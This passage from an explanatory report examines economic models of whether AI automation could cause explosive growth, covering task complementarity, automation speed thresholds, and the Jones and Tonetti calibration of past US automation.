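Solving for consumption at time t and turning the result into a growth rate gives

growth rate of consumption = (A − d)/η

*GATE* sets d to 5% and η to 1.45 by default. With these values, people plan for their consumption to grow by about 10% a year if the interest rate is 20%, and by about 24% a year if it is 40%. If technology keeps improving at a constant rate, A grows exponentially, so the growth rate of consumption eventually grows exponentially too. People can consume this much only if they save enough to build the machines that produce it.

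The same formula gives their saving rate. Capital has to grow about as fast as consumption, so when A is large, they invest a fraction of output close to 1/η. The saving rate approaches 69% for η = 1.45 and 20% for η = 5. Less patient savers (with a higher d) would delay the acceleration but end up with the same saving rate. A high η slows growth permanently, but growth keeps accelerating as long as η is constant.

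The argument fails if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. To hold consumption growth at 10% while the interest rate rose from 20% to 40% and then to 80%, η would have to rise from 1.5 to 3.5 to 7.5. At 7.5, doubling someone's consumption would make an extra dollar worth less than a hundredth as much to them. People would be so nearly satisfied that they would hardly be willing to delay consumption, even for an enormous return.

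The limited evidence points the other way. *GATE* cites a large review of estimates in which people in richer countries were more willing to shift consumption to the future in return for interest, which corresponds to a lower η. But those comparisons are between today's countries, so we can't infer from them how people would behave if they were a thousand times richer.

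## When tasks are complements: how fast automation must advance

Most of the thresholds so far assume that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so that AI's share of the work has the same effect however abundant AI labour becomes. If tasks are gross complements (σ below 1), the tasks that people still do limit output more as AI labour becomes more abundant. Whether growth explodes then depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks.

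Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and later manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. A growing share of spending therefore goes to industries where productivity is hard to improve. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

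### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion and colleagues built Baumol's idea into a model of automation. Capital does a fraction f of all tasks and people do the rest. With constant technology,

Y = [f^(1/σ)·K^ρ + (1−f)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When capital is plentiful, output approaches a ceiling of L·(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)). Automation raises this ceiling because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5, halving the number of tasks left to people quadruples the ceiling.

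Suppose machines take over a constant fraction μ of the remaining tasks each year. The ceiling then grows at the rate μ/(1−σ), and output eventually grows at the same rate. If μ is 1% and σ is 0.5, that rate is 2% a year. Growth is still 2% after 300 years, when people do only 5% of the tasks they did at the start.

Capital's share of income also levels off. Machines do more of the tasks, but the products of those tasks become cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on each. If people save a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital's share approaches 28%. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues it approaches about a third, so in both cases labour keeps most of the income even though its share of the tasks approaches zero.

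This could explain how two centuries of automation left growth and capital's share fairly stable. But the result requires automation to be the only form of technological progress, which Aghion and colleagues themselves consider too extreme. In another simulation, technology also improves by 2% a year, and automation advances just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates, because

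g_Y = g_A + f·g_K

If capital roughly keeps pace with output, growth is about 4% when machines do half the tasks and 10% when they do 80%. A constant capital share therefore does not guarantee steady growth.

The same reasoning applies to research. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, the researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. Technology grows at the rate

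g_A = r·[n + μ/(1−σ)]

With r at 0.32, population growth at 1%, and μ and σ as above, automation triples long-run technological growth from 0.32% to 0.96% a year, but growth does not explode.

### What replaces the automated share

In the models with AI labour, Z, we can write effective labour in the same way:

X = [f^(1/σ)·Z^ρ + (1−f)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The threshold conditions contain f because, in the Cobb-Douglas case, 1% more AI labour raises effective labour by f%. When tasks are complements, the percentage is instead

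ε = 1 / (1 + [(1−f)/f]^(1/σ) · (Z/L)^((1−σ)/σ))

When σ = 1, ε equals f. When σ is below 1, ε falls as AI labour becomes more abundant. In a competitive market, ε is also AI's share of all spending on human and artificial labour.

If σ = 0.5 and AI does half the tasks, ε is 0.5 when there is as much AI labour as human labour, but only about 0.01 when there is a hundred times as much. To keep ε at 0.5, AI would have to do 91% of the tasks by then.

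The 13% threshold for all four fields becomes a condition on ε, which must exceed 0.13. The automated share needed to reach that level rises with the amount of AI labour.

| AI labour relative to human labour | ε if AI does half the tasks | Automated share that keeps ε at 0.5 | Automated share that puts ε at 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 76% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 91% | 80% |
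| 1,000 | 0.001 | 97% | 93% |

Even in the first row, the last column is above 13%. If AI did only 13% of the tasks but supplied as much labour as everyone in the economy, each automated task would have more than six times as much labour as each human task, so adding more AI labour would raise output little.

### The speed condition

To find how fast automation must advance, divide ε by 1−ε:

ε/(1−ε) = [f/(1−f)]^(1/σ) / (Z/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

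A 1% rise in the ratio of AI to human labour lowers the right side by (1−σ)/σ%. To offset this, the ratio of automated to non-automated tasks, f/(1−f), must rise by at least (1−σ)%.

Davidson and colleagues give this as a sufficient condition for explosive growth. If the combined feedback from all fields already exceeds the threshold, and automation keeps up this pace in each field, the feedback stays above it. Aghion and colleagues had found that automation at the same speed, with capital in place of AI labour, would keep capital's share constant.

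The required speed of automation depends heavily on σ. If AI starts with half the tasks and as much labour as humans, then by the time it has a hundred times as much labour as humans, it must do 61% of the tasks if σ is 0.9, and 96% if σ is 0.3. How many years this can take depends on how fast AI labour grows. If σ were 0.5 and AI labour kept growing 3.5-fold a year, as it does at first in the simulation with 15% automation, the automated share would have to rise from 50% to 65% after one year, 78% after two and 87% after three.

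But the condition is stricter than an explosion requires, because automating new tasks raises output directly as well as keeping ε from falling. In the example, where AI labour grows a hundredfold and the automated share rises from 50% to 91%, effective labour increases 30-fold. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a constant share of 50%, it would increase only tenfold.

Slower automation can therefore be enough. Suppose that each 1% rise in Z/L cuts the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks by v%, where v is less than 1−σ. Once AI labour is abundant, effective labour follows its ceiling, which rises by v/(1−σ)% for each 1% rise in Z/L. In the threshold conditions, v/(1−σ) then replaces f. It must exceed 0.13 to meet the condition for all four fields, so with σ at 0.5, v must exceed about 0.07. Each tenfold increase in AI labour would have to cut the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks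 by only about 14%.

This low figure depends on the same high estimate of the returns to chip research as the 13% threshold. It also requires automation to speed up in calendar time, because AI labour multiplies ever faster on an explosive path and machines must take over the remaining tasks ever faster to keep pace. If they took over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, v would fall towards zero and growth would settle down, as it does in the model by Aghion and colleagues.

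Automation and AI labour may rise together, since better software contributes to both, but more chips running the same software would add labour without automating anything new. *GATE* assumes a schedule in which each tenfold increase in effective training compute automates another 15% of tasks. If AI labour also grew tenfold each time, f/(1−f), the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, would have to grow about 2.5-fold at each step, given *GATE*'s σ of about 0.6. The ratio grows threefold between 10% and 25% automation, grows somewhat less than 2.5-fold at each step between 25% and 85%, and becomes infinite at 100%. It is unknown whether real automation follows any such schedule.

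### Tasks that AI can never do

If every field of research and production has some essential task that AI can never do, growth does not explode, because the people doing that task limit effective labour however much AI labour is added. Aghion and colleagues accept this, and so do writers who expect very fast growth. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post based on a paper for economists, states that the task with the slowest productivity growth determines the long-run growth rate.

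The restriction to every field matters because, in the earlier model where machines do all the research, output explodes if r is above 1 even though people still do essential work in goods production.

The ceiling may also be very high, as it is in *GATE*. If AI can do 90% of labour's tasks, σ is 0.5 and people can move to the remaining tasks, output can eventually rise up to a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is growth of 26% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu call this a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output that doesn't permanently change its growth rate. They point out that growth can still pass their threshold of 30% a year if the rise is fast enough. The forum post reaches a similar conclusion with modified versions of an earlier model by Davidson, in which partial automation causes double-digit growth for decades before the remaining tasks slow it down.

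Full automation might not remove every bottleneck either. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 10^11 times as fast, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient because thermodynamics limits them. Aghion and colleagues warn that even with a superintelligent AI, growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. They consider a model in which AI improves its own intelligence explosively but physical tasks remain essential. Output explodes only if that intelligence can keep raising productivity in the physical tasks. If it can't, but machines can still do those tasks cheaply, the economy can grow by building more machines, much as in the model where machines build machines.

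### Automation against capital accumulation

There must also be enough machines to do the tasks that machines are capable of. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their model, tasks differ in how much computation they require, and the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do grows exponentially. If the complexity of human tasks follows a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If complexity has a maximum, machines eventually take over every task.

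In the case without a maximum, capital can grow by up to 18% a year with the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, where σ is 0.5. The speed of automation limits growth as long as machines take over less than (1−σ) × 18% = 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Above 9%, the supply of capital limits growth. The same factor of 1−σ appears in the speed condition.

The table shows the long-run results if people save 56% of output, the rate that the model's savers would eventually choose.

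| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth of output | Growth of wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

(Korinek and Suh's formal statement puts labour's share at 100% in cases like the third row, but it must fall to zero if output keeps growing faster than wages.)

In the last row, automation advances so quickly that there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. People then work alongside machines on the same tasks and earn no more than it costs to rent a machine. This can also happen temporarily. When Korinek and Suh simulate a burst of automation followed by slow progress on the remaining tasks, wages collapse, then start rising again after about nine years, once enough capital has accumulated.

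The model's growth never exceeds 18% in the long run, even with full automation, because technology other than automation stays constant. Korinek and Suh derive a threshold for explosive growth when machines also do research, but they assume σ = 1 for that result, and the threshold is the same as in the one-sector model.

### Hardware and software

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models complex tasks as a series of complementary steps. When machines take over some of the steps, demand for human work on the others rises, and the scarcity of that work holds back growth. People and machines change from complements to substitutes only when machines can do every step. Demand for human work then falls, and the bottleneck disappears.

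*Hardware and software* uses a related division for the whole economy. Hardware is the people and machines that carry out physical actions, and software is the human minds and computer programs that provide the instructions. Production needs both, so they are complements, but people and machines can replace one another within each. In US data for 1968–2019, machines provided a growing share of the hardware and programs a growing share of the software. Total software also grew faster than total hardware, which suggests that hardware could become the scarcer input.

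After full automation, the model predicts growth about ten times as fast as before. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain that this is because output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots once human thinking no longer limits production. They expect that stock to grow at 20–30% a year, following Moore's law.

This growth is exponential, and its rate is largely an assumption. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and other equipment stay plentiful and that AI does not speed up Moore's law. If it did, as in the models of chip research, growth could keep accelerating. The model describes lasting growth, so it doesn't rule out the large one-time gains that partial automation can bring when few tasks remain.

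### Bottlenecks inside research

Research may have bottlenecks of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI became much more capable. (He is one of Aghion's co-authors, and not the Charles Jones who proposed the law for technology.)

Research tasks are complements in his model, and the laboratory spends a share s of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of

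(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, so s is about one third. With σ at 0.5, even infinitely capable machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest required things like microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The next table gives the upper limits when all machines are infinitely productive.

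| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible increase in the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of these tasks, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 80% of them, machines need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now. But if machines already do half of all research tasks, having them take over the rest without becoming more productive would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25.

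Benjamin Jones bases the value of 0.5 for σ on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks appeared to be complements in every field, and the median field had a σ of about 0.5. But the study inferred this from differences among the people in research teams, and AI may not combine with people the way people combine with each other. Jones also points out that computers have enormously sped up the arithmetic in economics without comparably speeding up progress in economists' understanding. This is good evidence that narrow improvements run into bottlenecks, but weaker evidence about an AI that could do most of a researcher's work.

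The results also vary by field. Benjamin Jones thinks a superintelligent AI could greatly accelerate pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly accelerate drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. (AI software research may be an intermediate case if experiments there need large amounts of computing power.)

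Benjamin Jones's model has no feedback from faster progress to larger research budgets, so it can't be used to determine whether growth explodes. It gives the immediate effect of better AI, which fades over time if ideas get harder to find. Feedback could add to the gains, but he expects a second bottleneck when research results reach the economy. If the products of different fields are complements, overall productivity depends most on the fields where progress is slowest. Speeding up chip design tenfold would then raise output only a little unless many other fields sped up as well.

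## A model fitted to past automation in the United States

*GATE* and the simulations by Davidson and colleagues rest on assumptions about how AI will take over tasks. Machines have long been taking over tasks, so one can instead measure how fast this happened and how it affected growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) do this for the United States since 1950 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, then simulate the future by treating AI as the latest form of automation. The paper is a draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. The main results below come from version 0.4 (March 2026), which was followed by version 0.5 in May.

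### Where the gains from automation come from

In this model, output requires a fixed set of complementary tasks, and either a machine or a person can do each one. New technology provides new ways of doing these tasks. For instance, farmers have tilled the soil first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

Firms hand a task to machines when machines become the cheaper option. At that moment a machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti therefore write the growth of productivity (output from given amounts of capital and labour) as

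productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's improvement and everything else, such as better products. It excludes rising education, which the official data already include as additional labour.

Jones and Tonetti separate the two terms using the automation rate μ, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises what each worker can produce by μ/(1−σ) a year, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. In US private business, μ was about 1.7%, so with σ at 0.3 this effect was 2.4% a year. Measured labour-augmenting technology grew by only 2.3% a year, which leaves −0.1% for the baseline. Total productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share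 of income averaged 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

This is a lower bound if newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines. For example, an early use of computers was to do long calculations that had taken people a lot of time.

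### Dating automation with ChatGPT

No official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead, an approach they call their "heroic measurement".

ChatGPT listed 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens in car making. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. ChatGPT then estimated what percentage of each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

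Every task counts equally in this average, so the result depends on how finely ChatGPT divides the work. The printed instructions for car making also refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

### Freezing automation in 1950

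Suppose machines had kept improving at their historical pace since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Because of Baumol's cost disease, people would have spent a shrinking share of their income on the tasks that machines already did. By Jones and Tonetti's calculation, capital's share of income in private business would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in machines would then have made almost no difference to output.

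| Sector | Automation frozen in | Actual productivity growth a year | Share of that growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 20% |

The loss is larger for private business than for most industries partly because the freeze starts earlier. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

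The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high, the baseline would rise to 1.1% a year and account for nearly all productivity growth. The machine advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and freezing automation might have reduced productivity growth by only about 3%. These estimates are still lower bounds, so the true loss could be larger, but the evidence would no longer show that automation was important.

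The result also depends on σ. At σ = 0.1, the loss is 57%. At σ = 0.5, it is 134%, so productivity would have fallen without further automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides from January, used σ = 0.5 as the main case. In that case, halving the automation rate reduced the loss from 134% to 45%.

### Making some tasks infinitely productive

The same production function gives a simple answer to a question about AI: how much would output rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed? Let those tasks account for a share s of all costs. When tasks are complements, an infinitely productive task no longer limits output, but the remaining tasks, with a cost share of 1−s, still do. Output rises by a factor of

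(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When s is small, the percentage gain is about σ/(1−σ) times s. At σ = 0.5, the gain roughly equals the tasks' share of the economy.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 times as high | 1.02 times |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times |

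The figure for cognitive work is based on the assumption that such work earns half of labour's income, which is about two thirds of GDP. If AI took a decade to produce the 50% gain, growth would be about four percentage points a year higher during that decade but not afterwards. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from an essay by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% at σ = 0.2 and 35% at σ = 0.3.

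These figures are small partly because the formula treats displaced workers as idle. If all cognitive workers moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Once firms had built enough capital to restore the old ratio of capital to output, output would be 2.7 times its starting level. The formula also omits any effect of AI on research. It is therefore a poor guide to outcomes over several decades, though it explains why nearly free software would not make an economy rich.

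### Why the elasticity might be 0.3

Part of the evidence on σ comes from studies of how firms substitute capital for labour. When wages rise, firms use more machines in tasks that machines already do, and they also automate new tasks. The elasticity measured in these studies includes both responses, but the σ in this model covers only substitution between tasks, with the set of automated tasks held fixed, so it should be lower. Jones and Tonetti cite the estimate of 0.3 by Gechert and colleagues and two other studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

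Data on computers also suggest that σ is not above 1. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and firms use computers for far more tasks than they did then. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% during the 1990s boom and has since fallen to 3%. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing would have increased that share. The data, released in December 2024, exclude the most recent spending on AI chips.

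A high σ would also be hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. At σ = 0.75, automation at that rate should have raised labour-augmenting technology by 6.8% a year, but that technology grew by only about 2.5%. Something else would have had to lower productivity by 4.3% a year for seven decades. σ could be higher if the true automation rate was lower than estimated. The evidence from the falling income share of computers doesn't depend on this estimate, but it shows only that σ is below 1 and can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.5.

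### The threshold

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of output on it, so machines that help produce goods also help produce ideas. Ideas follow the usual law, with λ = 1 and β = 3, so the returns to research r are one third. A 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes people θL% better at their tasks and machines θK% better at theirs.

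Suppose that output rises by 1%. Research spending rises by 1% and ideas eventually rise by r%. Jones and Tonetti show that output then rises by a further Φ%, where

Φ = r · [θL + θK · s*/(1−s*)]

and s* is capital's long-run share of income. The factor s*/(1−s*) reflects both the weight of machines in production and the extra capital that higher output pays for. Growth is explosive if Φ is above 1, just as it was when the loop gain was above 1 in the one-sector model. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth.

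They consider two calibrations. One continues the historical pattern of private business, where machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This gives θK = 4.13. The other lets machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, where the advantage was 9.5 points, which gives θK = 9.96. In both, θL is 0.5 and s* is about 36%, so

Φ = ⅓ · (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95 for past patterns

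Φ = ⅓ · (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57) = 2.06 for computers

The first result is very close to the threshold. With a long-run capital share of 38% instead of 36%, Φ would reach 1, and the actual share was already 42% in 2023. (The paper's parameter table implies an s* of 41% and a Φ of 1.13. Swapping two neighbouring entries reproduces all the reported results, so the table probably has them in the wrong order.)

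Jones and Tonetti also relate Φ to quantities that one can measure:

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + μ/(1−σ)] / growth of output

With people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, this gives the following values.

| Automation rate μ | Φ at σ = 0.2 | Φ at σ = 0.3 | Φ at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the measured rate) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
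| 4% (computers) | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

At the historical automation rate, growth becomes explosive when σ is above about 0.32. The January slides used a σ of 0.5, and Φ for past patterns was 1.40, so growth was explosive, although the rough formula put the explosion 178 years away.

The returns to research don't appear in this version of the formula. If r was higher than one third in the past, ideas accumulated faster and each one must have improved machines less, since the historical growth of machine productivity is given. But if AI raised r from now on, Φ would rise in proportion.

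### Two simulated futures

| | Past patterns continue | Machines everywhere improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Eventual result | Growth of 19% a year | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The eventual growth rate of 19% a year comes from putting Φ = 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year into the long-run formula. With Φ = 0.90 the rate would be 9%, and with no population growth it would be zero. The economy approaches the long-run rate so slowly that this rate is almost no guide to growth this century.

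Part of the early acceleration comes from a fading drag on productivity, not from the feedback between automation and research. The fit to past data implies that other influences lowered productivity by 0.6% a year, and this drag fades in the simulation. Once it had disappeared, growth would be at least 0.6 percentage points higher for that reason alone.

The predictions for the next few decades have barely changed between versions, although the conclusion about explosive growth has. In the January version, with σ at 0.5, income in 2060 was 19% above trend. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), slides that Jones showed in May, it was 15%. The model has to reproduce past growth whatever σ is, so every version starts from about the same place.

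The faster calibration has changed more. In the May slides, growth starts at 4.7%, then reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The simulation switches the whole economy to the faster pace in 2020, so it is better to read "2060" as 40 years after such a switch.

### Why the fast case still takes 40 years

Although Φ is about twice the threshold, growth does not explode within a few years, because the tasks that people still do are the ones at which machines are worst. The model assumes that machines must become about 15 times as productive relative to people, after allowing for higher wages, to halve the number of remaining human tasks.

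If machines improve by 9.5% a year relative to people and wages rise by about 4% a year, the number of tasks people do halves in about 20 years. Until then, the tasks people still do limit output. Later halvings come faster because growth and research speed up. If past patterns continue instead, the first halving takes about 50 years.

The one-variable equation from the start gives a similar picture. With p = 2.06 and an initial growth rate of 4.2%, x becomes infinite after

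1/(1.06 × 0.042) ≈ 23 years

The full model takes longer because capital and ideas both need time to accumulate, whereas the one-variable equation treats them as a single quantity.

In his slides, Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere", which overstates how fast it is. Productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year, but about 9 points of that were baseline growth. The simulation gives the rest of the economy only the industry's machine advantage and the faster automation that results from it. If the rest of the economy also had the industry's baseline growth, the economy would start out growing much faster than 4.2%.

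### If some tasks are never automated

In both calibrations above, people always do some tasks, but the share of tasks left to them shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti also simulate two alternatives.

If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes even if past patterns continue, as it does with full automation in the one-sector model. A Φ of 0.95 doesn't prevent this, because Φ describes an economy in which people always do some of the work.

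If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth can't explode in either calibration. It eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

If past patterns continue, one could not tell for about 75 years whether growth will eventually explode, because the last few tasks affect growth only when few others are left. People did 19% of tasks in 2023. At an automation rate of 1.7%, that share would take more than a century to fall to 3%, or somewhat less if automation sped up.

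### Whether AI breaks with the past

The main objection is that AI may automate work far faster than earlier machines did. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around the end of this decade and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, AI crossed an important threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. The effect would hardly show in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

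For the human share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, compared with about 4% in the computer industry. The automation rate in software has risen substantially over time, which hints at acceleration, but the data show nothing close to what this scenario requires. The scenario therefore requires a sharp break with the historical record, which the blog post predicts.

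Bayesian Investor also argues that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from a low σ, which he gives as 0.2, and that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The second claim holds in the model, because full automation leads to an explosion at any σ. The first is doubtful, because raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ by about a third, whereas moving from the automation rate of private business to that of computers doubles it.

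*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) accepts the accounting of past growth but doubts that its parameters will still hold with AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every machine, so innovators can't concentrate on the tasks that hold back growth, even though success there would pay most. AI might also help scientists combine earlier work, which would make ideas easier to find. If β fell from 3 to 2, Φ for past patterns would rise from 0.95 to 1.43.

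People may also keep doing the bottleneck tasks but do them better with AI's help. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, and people improve by 0.5% a year, a value that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. If AI raised that rate to 2%, Φ would be about 1.5, and growth with permanent human tasks would settle at 2% instead of 0.5%. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. The effect of adding them depends on whether they could do the tasks that machines are now worst at, because the model already lets machines replace people completely in any task the machines can do.

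Jones answers such arguments mainly with historical evidence. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet transformed the economy, and several of them automated parts of research, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the essay on which the slides are based, he writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after successful demonstrations, and that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them.

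These examples are good evidence that automating part of a job, or spreading a technology through the economy, takes longer than its inventors expect. They are weaker evidence about machines that can learn whatever part of a job is left. Jones calls faster growth "distinctly possible", and he and Tonetti regard their two calibrations as extremes, with the truth probably somewhere between them.

### The gap with the multi-sector results

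In Davidson and colleagues' multi-sector model, automating 13% of the work in every field is enough for explosive growth, and in one simulation growth becomes explosive after six years. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines already do 81% of all tasks, yet explosive growth takes 40 years in the fastest case. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Davidson and colleagues count only tasks that AI takes over from today's workers. Differences in the models' inputs explain much of the remaining gap.

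One difference is that Jones and Tonetti have a single kind of idea, with research returns of one third, while Davidson and colleagues give software returns of 1 and chips returns of 5. Setting the returns to one third for every kind of research lowers the four-term sum at full automation from 7.53 to 2.22 and raises the threshold from 13% to 45%. Jones and Tonetti's history averages chips and software with everything else, so it can't be used to tell whether the two should be treated separately.

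The elasticity σ matters even more. In the multi-sector model with 15% automation and equal amounts of AI and human labour, 1% more AI labour raises effective labour by 0.15% if σ is 1, but by only about 0.003% if σ is 0.3. At the lower elasticity, AI would have to do 36% of the work in each field to reach the threshold, and 93% once there was a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour.

A low σ also removes most of the initial burst of growth that the six-year result depends on. In the multi-sector simulation with 15% automation, output initially grows by about 23% a year. If Jones and Tonetti's fast case started at that rate instead of 4.2%, the explosion would be less than five years away under the one-variable formula, instead of 23.

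Davidson and colleagues raise the automated share all at once and then hold it constant, while Jones and Tonetti start automation at its historical pace and let it accelerate. With σ at 0.3, growth can become explosive only if automation continues until almost nothing is left for people to do.
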